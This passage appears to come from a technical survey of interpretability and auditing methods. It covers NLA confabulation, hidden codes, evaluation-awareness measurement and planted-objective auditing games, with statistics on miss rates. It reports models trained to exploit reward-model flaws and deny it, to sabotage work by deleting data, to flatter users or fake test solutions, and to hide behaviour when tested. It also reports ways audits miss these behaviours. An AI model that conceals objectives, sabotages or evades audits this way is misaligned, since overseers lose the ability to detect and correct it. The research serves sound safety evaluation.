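Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to look for themes and to trust recurring claims more. They ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text, counted how often a claim about the final token also appeared at earlier ones, and found that recurring claims were more likely to be true. This is a useful rule of thumb, but a pattern that the verbalizer learned in training would also recur.

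Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. They also trained their own, some with the same method and some with a modified reward they call Flow-NLA. A separate language model judged each claim against the text before the activation. The table shows the share of claims that the text contradicted or didn't support.

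| Model under study | Anthropic's NLA | Retrained, same method | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | not tested | not tested |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | not tested | not tested |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | none released | 81.3% | 72.8% |

These percentages probably overstate how often the descriptions are false. The judge sees only the text up to the activation, so it may count a correct prediction of the next words as unsupported. The percentages also can't be compared with Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6, because the judges and the texts differ.

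Descriptions full of false details can still be informative. When Lek and colleagues gave a language model only the description from one of Anthropic's open NLAs and ten possible continuations of the text, it picked the real one 97% to 99% of the time. It also correctly answered 79% to 86% of questions about properties of the text, such as its topic or tense.

The studies disagree on whether training makes the problem worse. Lek and colleagues found that false and unsupported content increased as reconstruction improved, by up to 11 percentage points late in training. They report correlations with FVE of 0.78 to 0.96, but for an index that also counts writing defects, so the correlations are weaker evidence about false claims alone. Anthropic found a flat rate, but in much larger models, which may explain the difference.

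### Identifying a state without describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the reward can't be expected to favour true descriptions. They invent a description whose first half links the activation to apologetic words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately". This identifies the activation and may be enough for the reconstruction. The second half describes what the activation does, namely that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. If this half doesn't improve the reconstruction, a trainer could delete it, or replace it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, without changing the score.

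This is the extreme case, as Šekrst and Geld acknowledge. In practice, the second half will often move the reconstruction a little, but the reward then depends on where the words move it, not on whether they are true. An explanation can therefore reconstruct an activation well and still make false claims.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the reconstructor can tell true claims from false ones by deleting claims one at a time and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting a true claim worsened it more on average than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one. Both trends were noisy on individual texts, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues regard the reconstructor as only a weak judge of single claims. Šekrst and Geld point out that one would expect this ordering if the score measured closeness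 to the subject, since true claims are on average the closest. All the deleted claims were also about the text, so the test did not cover claims about what the model was doing.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested Anthropic's NLA for Qwen2.5-7B by replacing claims instead of deleting them. Changing each of 1,517 specific claims to a false alternative made the reconstruction noticeably worse for only about 2% of them. This is a lower bound on the share of claims grounded in the activation, because the test is insensitive. In a control with a topic that the activation was known to contain, the test detected the topic only 28% of the time. However, simple classifiers recovered specific facts from the activations about a third as accurately as the general subject. Much of the detail may therefore be missing from the activation, and the verbalizer fills the gap with something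 plausible.

The forum post *fixing rewards for nla to reduce confabulation* seems to contradict this. It reports that invented names carried most of the information the reconstructor used, although 90% of the specifics were false. The two findings are compatible if a wrong name, such as "James" where the text had "Mike", still conveys that the text is about a man with an English name. Swapping in another such name would then barely lower the reconstruction score, while removing all names would lower it a lot. Dingeto also found that the score changed little under paraphrasing but fell sharply when he masked the content words.

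In Denamganaï (2026), *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, the reconstructor preferred an activation's own description to descriptions of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one claim made false, it chose correctly only 60.2% of the time, which is barely distinguishable from guessing with 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 points. The 60% is hard to read as a measure of truth because the experiment counts the NLA's own description as true, though it probably already contained false claims. The reconstructor was therefore often choosing between two partly false texts. Still, the result shows that a perfect score at telling activations apart is little evidence that a reader can trust a single sentence.

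Results from Flow-NLA, the modified method in the table above, suggest that the form of the reward causes part of the problem. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. A description that rules out north and south is informative, but the average of the remaining directions is still zero, so the best single guess doesn't improve and the description gets no extra reward. Lek and colleagues instead reward descriptions that help a model recover the activation from noisy versions of it. A noisy activation that could be north or east becomes easy to identify once the text excludes north. This change kept the descriptions about as informative and lowered the share of unsupported claims, though that share remained above 60%.

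### Codes that only the reconstructor can read

The two halves of an NLA train together, so they could develop a private code in which words have meanings no human reader would guess. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their passages or translated them into French, and gave the result to the reconstructor. FVE dropped only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. Summarising the descriptions or removing their contradictions lowered FVE substantially, but these edits also remove information. They conclude there is little evidence of hidden encoding. When Denamganaï had an uninvolved model rewrite the descriptions, the reconstruction changed by 2.1% of its distance to the reconstruction from a different activation's description.

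Rewording may miss a code that depends on content. If the pair has settled on "James" as a signal for something else, a French translation will still contain "James". Dingeto built small artificial worlds in which he knew what each activation contained, and such codes developed in all five runs of standard training. The original reconstructor relied on false words that an independent one, which had never seen the pair's outputs, mostly couldn't use. Between 53% and 89% of the coded claims mattered to the original reconstructor, but only 8% to 23% mattered to the independent one. True claims mattered to both. These were toy models with fixed sentence templates, so the result doesn't show that Claude's NLAs contain codes. An independent reconstructor is a stricter test than a paraphrase, and a developer could report both.

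### Starting from an irrelevant sentence, or a false one

The warm start could also lead NLA descriptions to repeat whatever Claude was asked to write. In a July 2026 experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, cited by Lek and colleagues, researchers tested this by appending the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every training summary. After the warm start, the verbalizer added the sentence to every description. Reinforcement learning then removed it completely in fewer than 100 steps, about 12% of the run. Descriptions were limited to 150 tokens, and a sentence that is the same for every activation takes up space without helping the reconstructor.

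The experimenters next had Claude weave a love of Carthage into the summaries. After 200 steps, 0.6% of descriptions still mentioned Carthage. At the end, 2 of 1,000 did, and neither expressed affection for the city. These results give some reassurance that training removes irrelevant habits. They also show that repetition is an imperfect sign of truth, since the sentence about Carthage appeared at every token until training removed it.

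In the last version, Claude wrote summaries that were related to the text but false. The experimenters compared the resulting NLA with a normal one.

| | Normal summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| True claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| True claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Reinforcement learning almost closed the FVE gap between the two NLAs, but hardly any of the claims became true. In the normal NLA, the share of true claims fell by almost two-thirds. Someone who saw only the final FVEs would think the two were nearly equal. The FVEs may have ended up close partly because Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when told to write falsehoods. An NLA trained on only the passage about the last word reached an FVE of 0.67.

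Training thus removed statements that carried no information, such as the one about Carthage, and kept false statements that varied with the text in a way the reconstructor could use, as expected from Šekrst and Geld's argument. The experiment used a small, old model and a fifth of the usual training documents, and the Opus 4.6 figures suggest that larger NLAs make far more true claims.

### Editing the text to change the model

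Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also have evidence that doesn't depend on the reward. They repeated the earlier study of rhyme planning on Claude Opus 4.6, using a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The NLA description at the end of that line mentioned "rabbit". They replaced the rabbit-related words with mouse-related ones, passed both descriptions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the resulting vectors to the model's activation. When the addition was strong enough, the model stopped ending the next line with "rabbit" and mostly used "mouse" or "house". This worked about half the time, and some of the completions were odd. Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on Claude 3.5 Haiku at a layer where earlier research had located the planning.

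A vector made from the word "mouse" might push any model towards "mouse", whether or not it had planned a rhyme. A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt offered a reward for even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always answered with an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description and steered the model with the difference between the vectors for the two versions. Odd answers became much more common, and the increase was larger than with a random vector, although the edit contained no instruction to give odd numbers. The behaviour was brittle, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

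Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captures the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation affects the choice but argue that a representation of the instructions, or a leaning towards certain answers, would respond to the same edit in the same way. Their objection is sound against the word "belief" but weaker against the claim that the activation carries information about the reward, which is still useful to know. Editing a claim that the researchers know to be false would be a good control. If that changed the behaviour just as predictably, successful steering couldn't distinguish true descriptions from false ones.

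The best corroboration came from outside the model. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. NLA descriptions referred to the user's supposed native language well before the switch, so the researchers suspected that some training examples paired translated questions with untranslated answers. They searched the data and found such examples. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tested NLAs where the answer was already known. It applied them to the difference between ordinary models and versions trained to conceal a secret word, and recovered the word for most of them. A correct lead is useful even if the surrounding details are wrong, as long as someone can check it.

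### Measuring suspicions the model doesn't state

No such check exists for the question that interests Anthropic most, whether a model suspects it is being tested without saying so. This suspicion, called evaluation awareness, matters because a model may behave better in tests than in use. Nobody can observe it directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked at whether their measure of it behaves as it should.

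For each transcript, the researchers got descriptions of 50 random tokens from the model's responses. A language model then judged whether each description referred to a test, and the transcript counted as aware if any of the 50 did. Two of the researchers labelled 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the language model on 97% of them.

As a control, they applied the measure to 50 ordinary coding sessions, and it flagged 2 (4%). Both were conversations about designing evaluations. They used 4% as an approximate noise floor and found a rate above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. In 7 of these 10, the model never stated a suspicion. Anthropic's announcement gives rates of 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding, 26% for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and under 1% for ordinary use of claude.ai.

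Adding a vector associated with being tested also raised the measured rate on all six evaluations tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate. Rewriting the prompts to look more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations tested, though several of the differences were within noise.

Readers can interpret these numbers because the developer published a control and a procedure along with the headline results. But the control had only 50 sessions, 2 of them flagged, so the true rate on ordinary coding could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. An evaluation with a 6% rate may therefore be no different from ordinary use, whereas 26% is hard to explain as noise.

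Because one token is enough to count a transcript as aware, the result also depends on how many tokens the researchers read. If the judge wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, independently of the others, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware by mistake. If it wrongly flagged one in 100, about 39% would. The 97% agreement with the hand labels doesn't show which error rate is closer to the truth, so the control transcripts are essential.

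In the blackmail test, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair. The model openly stated its suspicion more often than the NLA detected it. The researchers had read only 50 tokens of responses several thousand tokens long, and the statement took up a small part of each. But even the descriptions of tokens next to the statement showed no sign of suspicion, so reading more tokens might not fix the problem. Each description also takes about 500 tokens to generate, so reading every token of a long transcript is impractical.

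Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report this failure and warn that the measure is relative. A rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model believes it is being tested 20% of the time, and they recommend using the numbers only to compare evaluations or conditions. Šekrst and Geld add that the controls show only a difference between tests and ordinary use. A state that reflects artificial wording or a benchmark's format would pass every control. On SWE-bench, some of the descriptions counted as aware noted only that the task matched the benchmark's format, which doesn't show that the model suspected a safety test.

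Šekrst and Geld propose that developers publish the error rate on checkable claims next to the FVE, and separately list claims about what a state does, marked as hypotheses until an intervention has tested them. They would treat this error rate as a minimum for uncheckable claims. This is more a cautious default than a finding, since a claim that is harder to verify isn't necessarily wrong more often. For the Opus 4.6 NLA, they would assume that at least a third of thematic claims about the model's thinking, and about three-quarters of specific ones, are unsupported.

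## How often analyses miss mechanisms known to be there

Checking an analysis against a text can reveal false statements but not omissions. To measure a miss rate, researchers plant a mechanism in a model, have other people or an automated tool analyse the model without information about what they planted, and count how much of the mechanism the analysis recovers.

Researchers test analyses on mechanisms they have built into networks themselves. In a small network, they can specify every connection in a circuit and score an analysis by the share of those connections it recovers. Nobody can specify a large language model in that detail, so researchers train one to have a particular objective or habit and check whether auditors identify it.

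### Small models with a known circuit

*Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that turns a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind language models. One program calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are a given letter. The compiler assigns each step of the program to particular attention heads and MLP blocks, so researchers know the exact circuit.

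Suppose such a model has 200 possible connections, 10 of which make up the circuit, and a circuit-finding method returns 12 connections, 8 of them true. Its miss rate is 20%, and a third of the connections it returned are false. With a looser threshold, the method might return 40 connections, including all 10 true ones. Its miss rate would drop to zero, but three-quarters of the returned connections would be false. A miss rate therefore means little without the number of false connections.

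Compiled models look very different from trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most of a compiled model's weights and activations are zero and that its features don't share space, whereas features in trained models are thought to. Because a method that works on compiled models might fail on trained ones, the team trained new transformers to carry out the same programs.

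Researchers decide in advance which head or MLP block should perform each step of a program. During training, they run the model on one input, replace the activation of one of these parts with its value from another input, and make the same swap in the matching step of the program. They train the model to match the program's output after the swap.

An earlier version of this training never intervened on the parts without an assigned step, so those parts could still influence the answer. Gupta and colleagues give the example of a model that should compute 3x + 2 using only one of its three parts. It can answer correctly every time, and pass every test on the assigned part, while the other two parts still affect the output. An analysis that reported those two parts would be right, but they would be scored as false alarms against the answer key. Gupta and colleagues therefore also swap activations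 in the unassigned parts and penalise any change in the output. They trained their main models until the models passed both kinds of test on every input in a separate set.

The collection has 86 models, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit. In a comparison of five circuit-finding methods on 16 of these models, ACDC, which tests connections one by one and drops those that barely affect the output, clearly beat a method that learns which heads and MLP blocks to keep (p ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison, on circuits worked out by hand, had not shown clearly which of the two was better. A quicker method that estimates each connection's effect from gradients did poorly, but a refined version was a strong competitor to ACDC.

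A good score on these models is a minimum requirement for a circuit-finding method, but it is weak evidence about the method's miss rate on Claude. Each model performs only one task. In the indirect-object model, each step of the circuit has its own layer, whereas in GPT-2 the circuit's 26 heads are scattered among 144. Gupta and colleagues did not test sparse dictionaries, because a model with one task has too few features for them to overlap.

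### Four teams and one hidden objective

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an auditing game that later studies reuse. The game concerns reward models, which imitate human judgement to score another model's answers during training. The researchers invented 52 flaws that reward models might have, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on made-up documents about these flaws, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them.

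The resulting model also exploited flaws outside the 47. These behaviours had in common only that the model had learned that reward models rate them highly, so the researchers concluded that it had acquired a general objective of getting high ratings from reward models. They then trained it never to admit to this objective.

Four teams who knew none of this investigated the model. They had to explain one of its odd behaviours and list others with the same cause. Three teams succeeded, after finding the few training documents that described the flaws. The fourth team, which had no access to the training data, failed. People outside a company normally lack that access too, so the fourth team's position is the closest to theirs.

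The best team needed one researcher and 90 minutes. It gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, then looked through the active SAE features until it found one whose example texts came from the planted documents. The researchers later found that searching the training data for text similar to that sentence brought up the same documents just as well, so the feature may not have revealed anything the model was hiding.

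The features did help in another case. A search based on the model's recipe for an omelette with chocolate returned only other recipes, but some of the features active while the model wrote the recipe were about reward-model flaws. The researchers switched these features on and off and confirmed that they made the model add chocolate. Anthropic still concludes that the work doesn't show whether interpretability is useful for audits in practice.

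### Replacing the auditors with agents

Human auditors can play a game like this only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced them with language models that use tools on their own and can start afresh for each run. Their investigator agent could chat with the model, search its training data and inspect its features, and it solved the same game in 13% of runs. Many runs failed because the agent fixated on an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and had another process combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

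The miss rate for the same planted objective was 87% or 58%, depending on effort. If single runs were independent, at least one of ten would succeed about 75% of the time, but someone would still have to recognise the correct report among the wrong ones. A miss rate should be reported with the budget and the rule for combining runs. Bricken and colleagues also developed their agent on the same game they used to test it, which may have made the results look better despite their precautions.

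Another of their agents holds hundreds of conversations with a model to look for anything worrying. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person has to review the many suspicious transcripts it produces. A third agent writes tests for a behaviour that researchers name in advance, and 88% of its runs produced a test that could distinguish models with the behaviour from models without it.

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the game to test natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into text. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it didn't know about the original game. The auditor could win by establishing that the audited model knew its odd behaviours exploited documented flaws in reward models.

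Agents with an NLA but no training data won 12% to 15% of the time, according to Anthropic's announcement. Without an NLA, they won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then read NLA descriptions of this as a known reward-model bias.

Sparse dictionaries didn't reliably help in any set-up. They had features for individual quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias. In Bricken and colleagues' study, agents had succeeded with a dictionary trained on text that included the planted documents, and failed with one trained on text without them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained both their dictionary and their NLA on generic text only. However, they built the NLA from a copy of the planted model, so it started with whatever that model had learned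 from the documents.

Agents that could search only the first stage of training data, which contained the planted documents, did better than agents that could search all of it. Agents with all the data expected the problem to come from later training and mostly looked there. NLAs improved their win rate, but didn't help agents with only the first stage, because those agents found the documents almost immediately by searching for "reward model". NLAs didn't significantly increase the number of quirks the agents found.

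Two choices may have made the NLA result better than it would be for an unfamiliar model. First, the researchers read activations at the layer where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained at a later layer mentioned specific quirks but never the reward model, and an auditor of a new model wouldn't know which layer to choose. Second, the researchers changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from inside the model, because they thought the old rules undervalued it. That change is reasonable, but it favors the tool that produces such evidence. Even so, the best tool in the hardest condition missed a known objective about 85% of the time.

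### Fourteen behaviours in 56 models

When a test uses only one planted objective, a tool's success may depend on the peculiarities of that objective. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in the open model Llama 3.3 70B, including flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and inventing citations on AI safety.

The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that showed it or on 40,000 documents that described it. They then trained each model not to confess. The milder version of this training showed the model good answers to attempts at extracting a confession, and the stronger version also penalised confessions. This gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. The researchers confirmed that every model showed its behaviour more than the original Llama did, so that an auditor's failure to find a behaviour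 would not simply reflect its absence.

The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model. It could always chat with the target, and in most set-ups it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each tool, or 896 times per tool.

| Auditor's tools | Success rate |
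|---|---|
| Chat and scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Chat and scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't examine the model's internals. Text completion has the model continue raw text outside the chat format, user sampling has it write the user's next message, and prefilling supplies the first words of its answer. "Scaffolded" means that a second language model writes many varied prompts for the tool. Without these prompts, the tools did no better than chat alone, partly because the agents often didn't use them. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never tried it.

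Tools that read or change activations helped only on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confessing, where they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models that were trained on conversations and had the same milder training, the rate hardly changed. On models with the stronger training, the success rate was 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points lower with these tools than with chat alone.

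Sparse dictionaries provided little benefit overall but helped with one behaviour, a bias against AI regulation. In one model, the agent found this bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with dictionary features and 15 with scaffolded text completion. In another case, the features pointed to competitive programming formats, a good clue that the model fakes solutions to programming tests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never found the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. Because of it, a tool can reveal the evidence without changing the audit's miss rate.

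### An audit with innocent models

In the games so far, the auditors were looking for something that was there. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave the auditor three versions of an internal Claude model trained to sabotage work at Anthropic, for instance by deleting data, and two harmless versions with no planted goal as controls. The audit tested behaviour and used no interpretability, but the same design would suit an interpretability audit equally well.

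An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations with each model, and a researcher who usually takes part in Anthropic's audits had two hours to judge which of the five models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly. He put the probability of being a saboteur above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model.

On their own, the automated agent's summary and scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had flagged incriminating conversations with the other two, but these had little effect on an average over thousands of conversations, many of which showed some erratic behaviour. The saboteurs weren't trained to hide, so the result applies only to open sabotage.

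### How much a small count can prove

Ten planted mechanisms sound like a respectable test. If an audit misses a share m of all such mechanisms, and the cases are independent, its chance of catching all of n planted ones is (1 − m)ⁿ. With a miss rate of 26% and ten cases, this is 0.74¹⁰, or about 5%. An auditor who finds ten out of ten can therefore rule out miss rates above 26% with 95% confidence, but not a rate of 20%. In general, the highest miss rate still compatible with a perfect record is

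m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

To show that the miss rate is below 5%, an auditor needs 59 planted cases without a miss, or 93 with a single miss. Showing that it is below 1% takes 299 cases without a miss.

If an audit misses some cases, the exact binomial method gives a lower and an upper bound on the miss rate. For six misses in 20 cases, the estimated rate is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of 12% to 54%. The intervals for the audits above are even wider.

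| Audit | Missed | 95% range for the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Four human teams, one objective | 1 of 4 | 0.6% to 81% |
| Bricken and colleagues' conversation agent | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Treutlein and colleagues, human and agent | 0 of 3 | 0% to 63% |
| Treutlein and colleagues, agent alone | 2 of 3 | 9% to 99% |

The range for the four teams covers only the chance that a similar team would miss this particular objective, because the researchers planted no others.

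The same distinction matters for the 896 runs per tool in *AuditBench*. With chat alone, the agent identified an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but identified a tendency to agree with users who are wrong in only 17 of 64. A developer would therefore report a miss rate of 6% after planting only the first behaviour, or 73% after planting only the second. More runs on the same behaviours make these figures more precise but don't show how the agent would do on a behaviour outside the 14 tested.

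In the extreme case, the agent would always find some behaviours and never find others. A success rate of 35.5% would then mean that it finds about 5 of the 14 and misses 9, and the range for the miss rate would be 35% to 87%. If all 896 runs were independent, the range would be only about 61% to 68%. The correct width is somewhere between these two, so a report should state the number of different mechanisms as well as the number of runs.

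### What a clean audit means

Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden objective, and an audit misses 30% of them and raises a false alarm on 5% of the others. It gives a clean result for 30 models with a hidden objective and for 855 without one. Of the 885 models with a clean result, 3.4% therefore have a hidden objective. In general,

chance after a clean result = p × m / (p × m + (1 − p) × (1 − f))

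where p is the chance before the audit, m the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate. The next table keeps p at 10% and f at 5%.

| Miss rate | Source of the miss rate | Chance of a hidden objective after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | Low end of the range for 6 misses in 20 | 1.4% |
| 30% | 6 misses in 20 | 3.4% |
| 42% | Best tool in *AuditBench* | 4.7% |
| 54% | High end of the range for 6 misses in 20 | 5.9% |
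| 85% | NLA agents without training data | 9.0% |

At the NLA agents' miss rate, the audit barely changes the auditor's estimate of the probability that a mechanism is present. Lowering that probability from 10% to 1% would require a miss rate below about 8.6%, and it would take at least 34 planted cases without a miss to show that the rate is that low.

Auditing twice may not get a developer there, because both audits may well miss the same things. If their misses were independent, two clean results would lower the 10% to 1.1%. But on a model that gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, the chat agent rarely found the behaviour and none of the tools that read activations helped. A second audit with similar tools would probably also come back clean and add almost no evidence.

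The 10% is also a guess, because nobody knows how often commercial models have hidden objectives. Readers who start from 1% or 50% will reach very different probabilities after the same audit, but they can all use the miss and false-alarm rates with their own starting estimates.

### Why false alarms belong in the report

An auditor who declares every model dangerous has a miss rate of zero. In the example with 1,000 models, the audit raises 115 alarms, of which 70 are correct, so a flagged model has a 61% chance of having a hidden objective. If the false-alarm rate were 20% instead of 5%, only 28% of the 250 alarms would be correct. Staff who have to follow up on every alarm might start ignoring them.

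False alarms also weaken a clean result, though less than misses do. With a false-alarm rate of 50%, the chance that a mechanism is present despite a clean audit would be 6.3% instead of 3.4%.

An agent succeeds in *AuditBench* if one of its ten guesses is right, so the success rates don't penalise wrong guesses. A suspicious person might also list some of the planted behaviours, such as flattery and self-promotion, without looking at the model. A useful null baseline would be an agent that submits ten guesses without access to the target. Its success rate would show how much of the 35.5% comes from guessing alone.

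Some tools inherently produce false alarms. When Sheshadri and colleagues steered models towards honesty, the models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agents wasted effort on these false confessions.

It can be hard to say what counts as false, though. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that Llama had quirks before anyone planted any, so a "wrong" guess may describe a real problem. In the sabotage audit, one of the harmless models gave a clearly misleading report when acting as a monitor. The auditor was right to find this suspicious, even though nobody had planted the behavior. His verdict also depended on his threshold, because an auditor who acted on a probability much lower than 50% might have flagged the controls.

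If an analysis raises no false alarms on two clean controls, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 78%, by the same formula as for misses. To limit both rates equally well, a developer needs as many clean controls as planted cases. Showing that both rates are below 5% takes 59 of each, with no errors.

### How much looking inside adds

An interpretability team that finds 9 of 10 planted behaviours has added little if an auditor who only talks to the model also finds 9. The comparison should use the same models, time and auditor, with and without access to the internals. Suppose 10% of models have a hidden objective, conversation alone misses 40% of these, and adding interpretability tools lowers the miss rate to 30%. With a 5% false-alarm rate in both cases, a model that passes the audit has a 4.5% chance of having a hidden objective without the tools and a 3.4% chance with them.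 The tools account for 1.1 points of the reduction from 10%, and conversation accounts for the rest.

By this standard, interpretability tools have a mixed record. NLAs produced the clearest gain, from less than 3% to between 12% and 15%. In *AuditBench*, the gains were small and limited to the easiest models. In the game with human teams, text search did as well as the dictionary on the winning prompt.

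Interpretability tools may become more useful to auditing agents than they were in *AuditBench*. The auditor was a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap between what a tool reveals and what an agent does with it may narrow as agents improve. They also had to filter the output of their dictionary and other tools in several steps before agents could use it, so better preparation could help too.

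A second reply is that conversation will work less well on models that recognise a test and adjust their behaviour, while activations might still reveal that they are doing so. Treutlein and colleagues list such models among the cases their audit didn't cover. The reply is plausible, but in *AuditBench* the tools that read or change activations lost their advantage on the models trained most strongly against confessing, even though that training targeted what the models say and wasn't intended to defeat interpretability.

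### Do planted mechanisms resemble natural ones?

All these miss rates are for mechanisms that researchers planted. Sheshadri and colleagues think theirs may be easier to find than natural ones, because training on a narrow set of examples changes a small and readable part of the model. An objective that emerged gradually over training might not do this. The Haiku objective also came with documents that explained it, and NLA agents succeeded by finding descriptions that matched them. An NLA might have no convenient name to produce for a motive that nobody has written about. The auditors also knew that something was wrong with the model, so they had a reason to keep looking that a real auditor lacks.

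In other ways, planted mechanisms may be harder to find than natural ones. Researchers trained most of these models to conceal what they had planted, whereas many natural faults are easy to see. For example, people could tell without a special tool when early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 answered in Russian.

Sheshadri and colleagues respond to this uncertainty by planting each of 14 behaviours in several ways. Averaged over all tools, auditors missed the behaviour in 48.7% of runs on models trained on documents with the milder training against confessing, and in 77.8% of runs on models trained on conversations with the stronger training. Since nobody knows which kind of training best imitates a natural objective, a developer should report the range of miss rates, not just the average or the rate for the easiest kind.

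If planted mechanisms are easier to find than natural ones, failures on them are more informative than successes. A tool that can't find an objective with its own documentation is unlikely to find one without it, but a tool that succeeds might still miss a natural objective. This argument doesn't apply to models trained heavily to conceal their objectives, which may be harder to find than any that arise naturally.

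Sheshadri and colleagues released their models, agent and scoring system, and Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists an open-source replication of the reward-model game from December 2025. Anyone with enough computing power can therefore check a new tool's miss rate on these models. Outsiders can check the miss rate on a company's own models only if the company plants mechanisms in those models and lets them search.

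Auditors could also be tested on natural faults with a confirmed cause, such as the switch to Russian. A company could give the old version of the model to auditors who don't know the cause and count how many find it. There would be few such cases, and they would all be faults that someone had already noticed, so the resulting miss rate would probably be too low.

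## Comparing the numbers across developers, and inflating them

If two developers each publish a score of 0.7 for their analysis, the scores may be unrelated. Even two scores for the same dictionary can measure different things. Chanin ran the SAEBench tests on one of Google's Gemma Scope dictionaries, for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and it scored 0.706 on causal editing and 0.722 on sparse probing. Attribution graphs and natural language autoencoders (NLAs) have also scored about 0.7, on two other scales.

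| Score | What it measures | What an analysis with no content would get |
|---|---|---|
| 0.706, causal editing | Average of two shares: target facts that changed and other facts that stayed the same | About 0.5, for an edit that does nothing |
| 0.722, sparse probing | How accurately a single feature sorts texts into two classes | 0.5, by guessing |
| 0.70, completeness of a pruned attribution graph | Share of the input to the graph's nodes that doesn't come from errors | 0 |
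| 0.6 to 0.8, FVE of Anthropic's NLAs | Share of the variation in activations that the descriptions preserve | 0, by always predicting the average |

When guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1, a score of 0.7 is only 40% of the way between them. Scores from tests with the same name may not be comparable either. SAEBench contains two versions of sparse probing, one with 5 sets of texts and one with 113, and the same dictionary scored 0.722 on the first and 0.763 on the second.

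### What has to match

Two reconstruction scores are comparable only if they were measured at the same place in the model, on the same kind of text, and with the same L0, dictionary width, activation normalisation and ablation baseline. The models should also have a similar size and loss.

Reconstruction error can depend more on where in the model it is measured than on anything the developer does. *DifFRACT* (2026) describes 32 dictionaries for FLUX.1 schnell, an open image generator that processes the prompt and the image in separate streams. By the end of training, the error was between 0.1% and 1.1% in the text stream and between 4% and 30% in the image stream. Different models also have no common layer at which to compare error. Layer 12 is near the middle of a 26-layer model but near the start of an 80-layer one.

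Matching the text also means leaving out the same tokens. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* drops the first token of each text and every activation more than ten times as long as a reference length. Another team might keep both and get a very different FVE from the same dictionary, because a few extreme activations can supply most of the variance, as Delisle and Tan showed.

Developers can match L0 and width if they publish scores for a range of both. They can deal with differences in normalisation and ablation baseline by stating which they used and publishing the underlying losses, since the same dictionary can score 97%, 94% or 85% depending on the formula. But nobody can match the size and loss of two commercial models, and outsiders rarely have what they need to convert a rise in loss into training compute.

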